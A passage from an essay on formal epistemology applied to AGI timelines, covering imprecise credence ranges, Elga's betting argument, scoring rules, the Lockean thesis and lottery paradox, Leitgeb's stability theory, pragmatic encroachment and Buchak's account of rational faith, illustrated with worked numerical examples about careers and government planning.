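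If someone is equally confident that AGI will first arrive in the 2030s, that it will first arrive in the 2040s, and that it will first arrive in one of those two decades, no positive probability can represent their confidence. If each decade has probability x, the two together have probability 2x, which equals x only when x is zero. Zero can't represent ignorance, because Bayes' rule can never raise it.

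Norton's argument is convincing when applied to complete ignorance, but nobody who has read about AI is completely ignorant about it. We know that brains exist, that many forecasts have failed and that AI has improved quickly, and we have good reason to think AGI is more likely to arrive by 2100 than by next week. The argument is more useful as a warning against saying "50%, because I have no idea", since 50% is a much more definite opinion than it sounds.

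### How a range responds to evidence

Suppose someone's credence that a system will meet LEAP's definition by the end of 2040 ranges from 10% to 70%. We can picture this range as a committee whose members each assign an exact probability to every claim. When new evidence arrives, each member applies Bayes' rule.

Say that a system passes Hassabis's Einstein test by deriving general relativity, and every member thinks a pass is three times as likely if the claim about 2040 is true as if it is false. Later, an independent result of the same strength arrives:

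| Committee member | At the start | After the Einstein test | After the second result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Middle | 40% | 67% | 86% |
| Highest | 70% | 88% | 95% |

The Einstein test raises every member's credence but leaves the range about as wide as before. Each result multiplies every member's odds by the same number, so the highest member's odds stay 21 times the lowest's. The range narrows after the second result only because probabilities bunch together near 100%. The lowest member would need evidence with a combined factor of 81 to reach 90%.

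Members can also disagree about what a result means. Some might think a narrow system could pass the Einstein test, so that a pass should multiply the odds by only 1.2. If the committee has members of both kinds at each end of the range, a pass widens the range from 10–70% to 12–88%, even though every member counts it as evidence for AGI.

### The range that never narrows

A range from 0 to 100%, which sounds like the most modest answer, leads to belief inertia, where even strong evidence leaves the range unchanged. Suppose that evidence multiplies the odds for every probability in the range by 100. A starting probability of 1% rises to about 50%, but one of 0.01% rises only to about 1%, and the range includes even lower starting points. Every probability between 0 and 100% can still be reached from some starting point, so the range still runs from 0 to 100%. Someone who started with this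 range for AGI by 2040 could watch machines take over one profession after another without the range changing until a system met the definition of AGI.

The statistician Peter Walley accepted this result. He regarded complete ignorance as a trivial state that leads to trivial conclusions, and pointed out that evidence can change a slightly narrower range. A range of 1% to 99%, for example, becomes 50% to 99.99% after the same evidence. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, concludes that a range from 0 to 100% is never right.

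Another proposal is to dismiss committee members who thought the evidence very unlikely. Suppose the evidence had a 50% chance of appearing if AGI arrives by 2040 and a 0.5% chance if it doesn't. Members who started below about 9% gave the evidence less than a 5% chance. Dismissing them leaves members whose updated probabilities range from 91% to 100%. But the result depends heavily on the 5% cutoff, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has worked out the details of such a rule.

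Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, argues that inertia isn't a problem for a large class of imprecise credences. For example, a range of credences about a bent coin can escape inertia if every member starts as if two tosses had already been seen, and the members differ only in what share of those imaginary tosses were heads. Their initial credences that the next toss will be heads range from near 0 to near 100%. After 100 real tosses with 60 heads, they all lie between about 59% and 61%.

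This works because the coin provides many similar trials. AGI can arrive for the first time only once, so Rinard's and Walley's advice is more useful here. However, anyone who starts with a lower limit of 10% or an upper limit of 70% has to justify that limit, much as someone with a single probability has to justify that number.

### Evidence that widens the range

Roger White, another philosopher, pointed out that learning something can turn an exact credence into a range, an effect known as dilation. Suppose an insider knows whether a company has secretly built AGI, and your credence that it has ranges from 10% to 70%. The insider writes the true answer, "yes" or "no", on the heads side of a fair coin and the false answer on the tails side, covering the original markings. Your credence that the coin will land heads is 50%.

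The insider tosses the coin and you see "yes". The coin has landed heads if and only if "yes" is the true answer, so your credence in heads must now equal your credence that the company has AGI, which is 10% to 70%. If you had seen "no", your credence in heads would have become 30% to 90%. White found this absurd because the word you see seems to be no evidence of how the coin landed. You also knew before the toss that either word would replace your 50% with a wide range, so it is unclear why you should not have adopted a wide range already.

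The usual reply is to consider the committee one member at a time. A member who is 70% sure that the company has AGI should treat "yes" as evidence of heads, and a member at 10% should treat it as evidence of tails. Only a member at exactly 50% can ignore it. No member expects their probability of heads to change on average. The member who is 70% sure of AGI will put heads at 70% after "yes" and 30% after "no", which are equally likely, so the average is still 50%.

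This reply shows that the reasoning is consistent, but dilation can still give a person a reason to avoid free information. Before you look, a bet that wins $12 on heads and loses $10 on tails has an expected gain of $1 under every member of the set. After you see "yes", it has an expected loss of $7.80 under the member that puts heads at 10%. A cautious person who refuses any bet with an expected loss under some member would therefore take this bet before looking but refuse it afterward, and might prefer not to look. A person with a single credence would never have a reason to avoid looking in a case like this.

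Dilation also weakens one of the arguments for ranges, because if a range can widen when you learn more, its width isn't a reliable measure of how much evidence you have. Two equally reliable witnesses who contradict each other can also leave you with a wide range, even though you have more evidence than before they spoke.

### Elga's two bets

The best-known argument for single numbers is about money. Elga imagines offering someone two bets in quick succession. Applied to the claim that AGI will arrive by the end of 2040, they are:

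| | AGI arrives by then | AGI doesn't arrive by then |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |

The person knows that both offers are coming, cares only about money and won't change their mind about AGI in between. Refusing both bets means giving up a certain $5, and Elga thinks no perfectly rational person would do it. Someone with a single credence will always take at least one, because Bet A is worth taking below 60% and Bet B is worth taking above 40%. But if the person's range is 10% to 70%, some members of the committee favor each bet and others oppose it. If that makes each bet optional, the person may refuse both.

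Elga considers several ways to prevent this. The person could always bet according to the middle of the range, 40%. But then they would value a ticket that pays $100 if AGI arrives by 2040 at exactly $40, and if the evidence can fix that price, it can just as well fix a credence of 40%. Or refusing Bet A could narrow the person's range to 60–70%, so that they accept Bet B. They would then be changing their mind about AGI without any new evidence, which Elga compares to becoming confident that it will rain because you have put on a poncho.

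A more natural solution is to plan to take Bet B if you refuse Bet A. Elga objects that after you refuse Bet A, Bet B has the same possible gains and losses as if nobody had offered you Bet A. A person who cares only about money therefore has no reason to treat Bet B differently in the two cases.

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, was among those who replied that some rules for ranges do forbid refusing both bets, and Elga has acknowledged this in an erratum. One such rule is cautious but looks ahead, judging each option by the committee member who expects the worst from it. If you take Bet A, you will add Bet B, because the two together guarantee $5, while the member at 70% expects Bet A alone to lose $2.50 on average. If you refuse Bet A, you will refuse Bet B too and end up with nothing. Foreseeing this, you take both. Elga's objection to plans doesn't apply, because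 accepting or refusing Bet B leads to different outcomes for someone who already holds Bet A than for someone who doesn't.

Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, think Elga demands too much of people who make choices in sequence. Levi had already accepted that a rational person might refuse both bets in such a case. His view is hard to believe when the person knows that taking both bets guarantees $5. But the example seems to show only that people who use ranges of probabilities should plan ahead. It doesn't show that the evidence about AGI supports a single number.

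### What a single number is good for

A single-number forecast is easy to score. A common method squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 40% gets a penalty of 0.36 if AGI arrives and 0.16 if it doesn't. A person whose credence is 40% does better to report it honestly, with an expected penalty of 0.24, than to say 10%, with an expected penalty of 0.33.

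A range is much harder to score than a single probability. If we give it the score of its best member, anyone can get a perfect score by saying "0 to 100%". If we use its worst member, a range of 10–70% scores 0.81 if AGI arrives and 0.49 if it doesn't (lower is better), and 40% beats it either way. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, prove that no scoring rule for ranges gives people the same strict incentive to report their actual opinion that a rule for single probabilities can. *Imprecise Epistemic Values and Imprecise Credences* replies that accuracy arguments against ranges fail if having a range means that there is no fact about which credence the person has. This may rescue the philosophical theory, but it doesn't help anyone decide which forecasters to trust.

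A single probability also forces people to make trade-offs. Suppose a precaution costs $30 million and saves $100 million if AGI arrives by 2040, so it is worth buying at any probability above 30%. Someone who says 40% has to buy it or explain why not, whereas someone who says "10% to 70%" can defend either decision.

Defenders of single numbers can also describe thin evidence by reporting a probability's resilience, or how well it would hold up against new evidence. After 50 heads in a hundred tosses, one more head hardly changes your credence in heads on the next toss. If you have never seen the coin tossed, Laplace's rule of succession raises your credence from 50% to 67% after a single head. Similarly, two people might both give AGI by 2040 a 40% chance, but one expects to stay within a few points of that next year, while the other sees a one-in-three chance of moving to 70% and a two-in-three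 chance of moving to 25%. Reporting resilience tells listeners a lot about the evidence, but it doesn't justify preferring to bet on red balls in Levi's urn, because a person who maximizes expected value ignores resilience when making a single bet.

### Choosing without agreeing on the odds

The two views can lead to different decisions. Suppose a government is choosing between three plans, whose costs depend on whether AGI arrives by 2040. The expected costs below are in billions of dollars, and the numbers are invented:

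| Plan | Cost if AGI arrives | Cost if it doesn't | Expected cost at 10% | At 40% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 70 |
| Prepare in stages | 45 | 20 | 22.5 | 30 | 37.5 |
| Prepare fully now | 0 | 60 | 54 | 36 | 18 |

A government with a single credence of 40% minimizes expected cost by preparing in stages. If its credence ranges from 10% to 70%, Levi's rule allows any plan that is best at some credence in that range, which includes all three plans. Levi then permits a second test, such as choosing the plan whose highest expected cost across the range is lowest. That plan is preparing in stages, at $37.5 billion, compared with $54 billion and $70 billion for the other two.

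The order of these tests can matter. If preparing in stages cost $40 billion whether or not AGI arrived, it would not be the best plan at any probability, so Levi's first test would exclude it. But its highest expected cost would be lower than the other two plans'. People who care most about avoiding a disaster will find it strange to exclude this compromise before comparing worst cases.

Sarma and colleagues recommend plans that do tolerably well in a range of futures. They want governments to be able to change their objectives, adapt to surprises and withstand shocks, and to decide in advance which events would make them reconsider. Their examples are AI completing several-week software projects by itself and AI doing more than half of AI research.

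Triggers can make a choice easier even if the range stays wide. In the example, doing nothing is best below about 27%, and full preparation is best above about 47%. If two triggers each multiplied the odds by three, the range would move from 10–70% to 50–95%. Members would still disagree about the probability of AGI, but they would all favor full preparation. A government that prepared in stages while it waited would need to know only whether the range was above or below 47%.

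### Answering the question

Someone who accepts Elga's view can put the probability that a system will meet LEAP's definition by the end of 2040 at "about 40%" and add that next year's results could easily change that estimate. They can admit that they haven't worked out their exact number, but they can't say that the evidence supports no single number.

A person who accepts Levi's view can put the probability of AGI by 2040 between 10% and 70% and decline to say whether AGI by then is more likely than heads on a fair coin. They can still say that it is more likely than rolling a double six, and no more likely than AGI by 2060, because every committee member agrees on those comparisons. They can't call it probable or improbable. Norton's view allows a completely ignorant person to give no number, but that person can't say that AGI is any more likely by 2060 than by 2040.

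A single number is better for a published forecast, because other people can check it against the outcome and compare it with rival forecasts. A range is better for explaining how much uncertainty the evidence leaves, but it is still a position. Somebody who puts the probability of AGI by 2040 at 10% to 70% disagrees with both a person who says 95% and a person who says 1%, and has to be able to explain why to each of them.

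## When a probability justifies outright belief

Public statements about AGI rarely come with a probability or a range. The investor Masayoshi Son announced at a press conference with Donald Trump in January 2025 that "AGI is coming very, very soon", a remark Hanna and Bender quote at the top of their essay. That March, the *New York Times* ran the headline "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming" (cited by the AI Now Institute). Sammons (2026) denies it just as bluntly in *No, Artificial General Intelligence is Not Coming*.

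People who believe outright that AGI will arrive, or that it won't, can plan on that without thinking about the odds. A credence doesn't settle whether they are entitled to do this. Someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century, as the median LEAP expert did, still has to decide whether to say that it is coming or only that it probably is.

### A threshold for belief

The simplest rule is that you may believe a claim when your credence in it is rational and high enough. The philosopher Richard Foley named this the Lockean thesis, after some remarks by John Locke. Believing that a claim is false takes an equally high credence in its negation. With a threshold of 75%, you can believe that AGI will arrive by some date if your credence is at least 75%, and that it won't if your credence is at most 25%. In between, you should believe neither. (If you have a range of probabilities,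 presumably all of it has to clear the threshold.)

The table applies two thresholds to the approximate credences that the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implies for the median expert:

| AGI arrives by the end of | Credence | With a threshold of 75% | With a threshold of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 20% | Believe it won't | Believe neither |
| 2050 | 40% | Believe neither | Believe neither |
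| 2065 | 60% | Believe neither | Believe neither |
| 2099 | 80% | Believe it will | Believe neither |

With the lower threshold, a person with these credences should believe both that AGI will arrive this century and that it won't arrive before 2040. They would agree with the first half of Sammons's summary that AGI "isn't happening any time soon, if ever". They would have to reject the title, because a flat denial is justified only by a credence in arrival of 25% or less.

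The choice of threshold therefore matters a lot, and evidence about AI can't settle it. One way to choose a threshold is to decide how bad a false belief would be. Suppose a true belief earns 1 point, having no belief earns 0 and a false belief loses 3. Believing a claim with probability p then has an expected score of p − 3(1 − p), which is positive when p is above 75%. If a false belief loses 9 points, the threshold is 90%. Two people with the same 80% credence could disagree about whether to say "AGI is coming" only because one of them minds mistakes more. Buchak notes in *Rational Faith and Justified Belief* that philosophers usually have something like 95% or 99% in mind. None of the claims in the table would meet that threshold.

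A person can set a strict or lenient threshold for belief, but should use the same one for believing that AGI is coming and for believing that it isn't. Someone who requires 95% confidence for the first belief but only 70% for the second is treating wrongly expecting AGI as a much worse mistake than wrongly ruling it out, and should explain why.

### A lottery of dates

The Lockean thesis has a well-known problem, which the philosopher Henry Kyburg illustrated with a lottery. The same problem arises with dates for AGI. Suppose someone gives each of the sixteen years from 2035 to 2050 a 5% chance of being the year AGI first arrives, which makes 80% for the whole period. With a threshold of 75%, they should believe that AGI won't first arrive in 2035, because they are 95% confident of it. They should believe the same about every other year up to 2050. But they should also believe that AGI will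 first arrive in one of those years, and these seventeen beliefs can't all be true.

Raising the threshold to 90% removes the belief that AGI will arrive during the period but leaves the other sixteen beliefs. A natural principle, called closure under conjunction, is that anyone who believes several claims should also believe all of them together. By that principle, this person should believe that AGI won't arrive in any of the sixteen years, a claim to which they give a probability of only 20%. Raising the threshold to 99% removes the beliefs about individual years, but the same problem returns with months. If each year's 5% is spread evenly over its months, the person is 99.6% confident that AGI won't arrive in any particular month.

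Only a threshold of 100% avoids the problem completely. Buchak, who calls this the Certainty View, points out that if you are completely certain of something, you should accept a bet that wins $1 if it is true and loses $1 million if it is false. But hardly anyone would take that bet on most of the things they believe. The view also implies that people with an open mind about AGI have no beliefs about when it will arrive.

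Many defenders of the Lockean thesis give up closure instead. Someone who writes a long history book can believe every sentence in it and also believe that it contains a mistake somewhere, which seems sensible because small doubts about each sentence add up. In the example, the person is 75% confident that AGI won't arrive from 2035 to 2039, but only 70% confident that it won't arrive from 2035 to 2040, so they can believe the first claim but not the second.

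This is a good description of how confidence works, but it makes beliefs risky to plan with. An official with the same credences might ask every January whether AGI will arrive that year, and not prepare if they believe it won't. As years pass without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the coming year rises, but only to 20% (0.05 / 0.25) by January 2050. The official is therefore always at least 80% confident that AGI won't arrive that year, so with a threshold of 75% they can believe this sixteen years in a row and never prepare. Yet from the start, there was an 80% chance that one of those beliefs would be false. To decide whether to prepare, the official has to ask whether AGI will arrive at any point in the whole period.

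### Beliefs that survive new information

The philosopher Hannes Leitgeb keeps closure by requiring more for belief than a high probability. In his stability theory, everything a rational person believes follows from a single strongest belief. Their credence in that belief must stay above one half (or some higher threshold) when they learn anything compatible with it. Their beliefs can't contradict each other, because they all follow from the same claim.

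The belief that AGI will arrive between 2035 and 2050 fails this test. Suppose it is the end of 2049 and AGI hasn't arrived. The belief could still be true, but only the 5% for 2050 and the 20% for "not in this period" remain, so the credence has fallen from 80% to 20%. Even "AGI won't arrive in 2040" fails. If the person learned that AGI would arrive in either 2040 or 2041, their credence would drop to exactly one half. With these numbers, the only claim about the date that passes is the empty one that AGI will either arrive in one of the sixteen years or not, so Leitgeb's theory resolves the paradox by leaving the person with no substantive beliefs about the date.

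The result changes if we divide the period differently. With two eight-year blocks at 40% each and 20% for anything else, news that rules out one block leaves 40% against 20%, so the credence is still 67% and the belief is stable. With four-year blocks at 20% each, news could leave 20% against 20%, which would lower the credence to 50% and make the belief unstable. Whether you may believe that AGI will arrive by 2050 therefore depends on how finely you divide the period. Leitgeb accepts that belief depends on the possibilities a person is considering, but this is awkward for AGI, because people switch between years, decades and centuries in a single conversation.

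Asking whether a belief would survive new information is still a useful test, and confident deniers often fail it. Suppose someone is 85% confident that AGI won't arrive this century. They think that machines have a 60% chance of being able to do half of all office occupations by 2040 if AGI is coming this century, and a 5% chance if it isn't. If they learned that machines had reached this point by 2040, their confidence in the denial should fall to 0.0425 / 0.1325, or 32%. Because the news doesn't contradict the denial, the denial wasn't stable enough to believe by Leitgeb's standard.

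### Whether the evidence is only statistical

Suppose you hold one ticket in a lottery with a million tickets. Before the draw, you are almost certain that your ticket will lose, but most people would hesitate to say that you *know* it will. If you then read in a newspaper that another ticket won, you do know that yours lost, even though newspapers may well misprint a number more than once in a million times. So whether you know something doesn't depend only on its probability. According to the philosopher Martin Smith, the difference is that a newspaper error would need an explanation, whereas your ticket winning wouldn't, since some ticket had to win.

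Some philosophers conclude that you should believe only what you are in a position to know, and that statistics alone don't put you in that position. Cases of this kind incline Buchak to think that no formula connects belief with credence. In Fred Dretske's version of the strict view, knowledge requires ruling out the relevant alternatives. To know that an animal at the zoo is a zebra, you have to be able to tell that it isn't a horse, but you don't have to check that it isn't a mule painted with stripes unless there is some reason to suspect this.

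Much of the evidence about AGI is statistical, like the odds in a lottery. The success rates of old technology forecasts, for example, are statistics about other cases. On this view, nobody should believe that AGI will arrive in a particular year, because if it arrives in 2041 instead of 2040, nothing will need explaining.

Other evidence concerns AI itself, including measurements of how long a task it can complete and what customers pay for it. This evidence is more than statistical, because if machines never learn to do office work, people will want to know what stopped the progress of the 2020s. But several possible explanations are ordinary. For example, governments might ban the research, or AI might stay best at work that a computer can check. These are relevant alternatives, and nobody can rule them out. So in March 2025 the government didn't *know* that AGI was coming, contrary to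 the headline, but that doesn't mean AGI isn't coming.

Sammons also goes beyond statistics by arguing that AI covers "only a thin slice" of what we call intelligence. But he would need to rule out both the possibility that AI will keep expanding to cover more of it and the possibility that the office work in LEAP's definition doesn't require the missing parts. So the knowledge standard doesn't allow a flat denial either.

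### Suspending judgment

If neither belief is justified, the obvious alternative is to suspend judgment. Friedman argues in *Suspended judgment* that this is, or at least involves, an attitude and not just a lack of belief. A person who has never heard of AGI neither believes nor disbelieves that it will arrive, but hasn't suspended judgment about it. In later work, including *Why Suspend Judging?* (2017), Friedman connects suspension with inquiry. Someone who suspends judgment about AGI's arrival treats it as an open question, rather than being indifferent to the answer.

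A person can suspend judgment about a claim and still assign it a probability, which doesn't have to be 50%. Someone whose threshold for belief is 90% and who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century suspends judgment, even though they think it is four times as likely to arrive as not.

Philosophers disagree about whether suspending judgment is just having a middling credence. On one view, belief is a credence of 1, disbelief is a credence of 0, and suspending judgment is anything in between. Friedman objected that a person may sometimes still suspend judgment when the evidence requires a credence of 0. *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022) replies that this objection relies on two different notions of rationality and two different ways in which evidence can be absent. The dispute makes little practical difference for AGI, because both sides allow someone with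 an 80% credence in its arrival to suspend judgment.

Agnostics can also act. The career advice group 80,000 Hours concludes that the forecasts "neither rule in nor rule out AGI arriving soon", and a reader can choose a job on that basis. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left the AI industry after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports Coxon's view that both companies were racing irresponsibly towards superintelligence and that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, said the risk could exceed 10% over the next decade. A person who accepted only the 10% figure would believe, on most thresholds, that AI won't kill everyone in that time, but could still have a very good reason to resign.

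### Whether high stakes raise the bar

Even if credences are enough to act on, outright beliefs save effort, because once you treat something as settled, you can stop thinking about the other possibilities. This works only when those possibilities wouldn't change what you should do. Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, among others, make this a condition of knowledge and justified belief. Their view, called pragmatic encroachment, implies that you need more evidence for a belief when more depends on it.

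Suppose that, compared with the safer choice, acting on a claim gains you b if the claim is true and loses you c if it is false. Then you should act on it only when your credence is above c / (b + c).

According to Huxiu's *Anthropic科学家：若AGI三年内到来，传统学术职业规划面临重构* (2026), Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a scientist at Anthropic, told a conference at Stanford in June 2026 that AGI might arrive within three years. He said that the computation used to train the largest models had grown about ten-million-fold in a decade. If AGI does come that soon, he argued, the usual path from a doctorate to a tenured job is no longer safe, and a single prompt to a new model might overtake two years of someone's work. Suppose a doctoral student could drop out to work on AI safety. If AGI arrives by the end of 2029, dropping out would be 6 points better than staying, on some scale of how well a life goes. If it doesn't,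 dropping out would be 4 points worse. The student should drop out if their credence that AGI will arrive by then is above 40%. For another student, who has children and no savings, the possible gain is the same but the loss might be 24 points, which would put the break-even point at 80%.

At a credence of 60%, the first student should leave and the second should stay. Neither should believe that AGI will arrive by 2029, since 60% is too low for any of the usual thresholds. A gamble can be worth taking at a credence far too low for belief. People who stake their careers on AGI therefore don't have to be sure of it, though they often talk as if they did, and their uncertainty doesn't make the choice irrational, as critics often claim. Much of Sohl-Dickstein's advice requires even less confidence. He recommends research that will keep benefiting as computing power and models improve, which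 seems sensible even if AGI takes much longer than three years.

Dismissing AGI can require more confidence than the usual thresholds for belief. Suppose preparing for AGI costs $1 billion and saves $50 billion if it arrives by 2035. Preparation is then worthwhile at any credence above 2%. An official who is 95% confident that AGI won't arrive by then passes the usual thresholds for believing that it won't. But at the remaining 5%, the expected savings are $2.5 billion, so the official would need to be more than 98% confident to treat the matter as settled when writing the budget.

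How confident someone must be depends on what they propose to do, so high stakes can count against believing that AGI is coming as well as against denying it. Suppose an official wants to cancel a school-building program because they expect AGI to make schools obsolete soon. If cancelling saves $10 billion when AGI arrives by 2035 and does $90 billion of damage when it doesn't, the official needs to be at least 90% confident that AGI will arrive by then to justify the decision.

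In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, declared that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" (Fortune, 2025). He argued that they had assumed one leading model would suddenly take off towards AGI, whereas several companies were competing vigorously. He wasn't saying that AGI would never arrive, and he was right that no takeoff had happened yet. But even the *AI 2027* scenario put the takeoff in 2027, so the lack of one in 2025 was weak evidence that it wouldn't happen, and not nearly enough reason for a government to stop planning for the possibility.

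The usual objection to pragmatic encroachment is that practical stakes aren't evidence. If a retired official and a serving one read the same reports and are both 95% confident that AGI won't arrive by 2035, it seems odd that only the retired one may believe it. Buchak describes a position that makes this less strange, in which credences should depend only on the evidence but outright belief can also depend on practical matters. The serving official is still 95% confident, but can't ignore the other 5% when setting a budget. Someone who dislikes this position could say that both officials believe AGI won't arrive by 2035 and only the retired one should act on that belief, which would lead to the same budget.

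### When commitment without more evidence is rational

Even an official or a researcher who accepts all this has to stop collecting evidence at some point. Buchak presents her theory of when it is rational to stop as an account of faith, including faith in a friend or a spouse as well as in God. You act on faith in a claim when you take a risk on it and commit yourself before looking for further evidence. For example, you confide in a friend without first asking around about whether they keep secrets. Faith in this sense doesn't require a higher credence than the evidence supports, and you can keep learning about the subject as long as you don't wait for the results before committing.

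To have faith in a claim, a person must also care whether it is true, not already be certain of it, and have some kind of positive attitude towards it. I can have faith that you will quit smoking, for example, but not that you will continue. Someone like Coxon, who dreads superintelligence, would hardly count as having faith that it will arrive.

I. J. Good proved that people who maximize expected value never do worse on average by considering more evidence before they decide, provided that gathering it has no downside. In *Can it be Rational to have Faith?*, Buchak responds to this result by arguing that faith can be rational when three conditions hold. Waiting must have a downside, or the person must give extra weight to bad outcomes. Their credence in the claim must already be high. And any evidence against the claim must be inconclusive, so that it could easily mislead them.

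Suppose a researcher is 80% confident that AGI will arrive by 2040. A career devoted to preparing for AGI is worth 10 if it arrives by then and 0 if it doesn't, while a conventional career is worth 6 either way. Committing to the AGI career now has an expected value of 8. The researcher could instead wait a year to see how the next AI systems perform. The chance of disappointing results is 20% if AGI is coming by 2040 and 70% if it isn't. After such results, the researcher's credence would fall to 53%, the expected value of the AGI career would fall to 5.3, and they would choose the conventional one.

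Waiting and then choosing has an expected value of 8.2, so the evidence is worth 0.2. If a year's delay reduces the expected value by 0.5, the researcher should commit now. If next year's results were certain to reveal the truth, they would be worth 1.2, and the researcher would do better to wait. If the researcher's credence were 50% instead of 80%, committing now would be worth only 5, less than the conventional career, and faith would be irrational. Buchak thinks it is sometimes rational for risk-averse people to turn down even free evidence, because they give extra weight to the chance that misleading results will make them abandon a good plan. She acknowledges that this part of the theory is controversial.

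In *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence* (2017), Buchak adds that faith helps people finish long, risky projects they might otherwise abandon. This applies fairly well to AI research, where forecasts such as Lifland's have moved later and then earlier again, and somebody who changed careers each time they moved would have finished little. But a researcher who can take a year's leave and return has less need for faith, since Buchak counts a trial period as a way of postponing the decision.

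The dismissive official usually fails to meet two of the three conditions. Even if they are 95% confident that AGI won't arrive by 2035, keeping a small team for another year costs little. And next year's evidence might be close to conclusive, for example if a system on the market did most office jobs well. Risk aversion wouldn't support the official's position either, because the worst outcome is that AGI arrives and nobody has prepared.

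Some officials have to act on the assumption that AGI won't arrive soon. For example, a minister may have to decide this month whether to open a medical school whose first students will qualify in the mid-2030s. The minister is 85% confident that the country will still need human doctors then. Waiting a year would leave hospitals short of staff, and no AI result expected in that time would settle whether the doctors will be needed. The minister can rationally approve the school now, for the same reasons that the researcher can commit to an AGI career.
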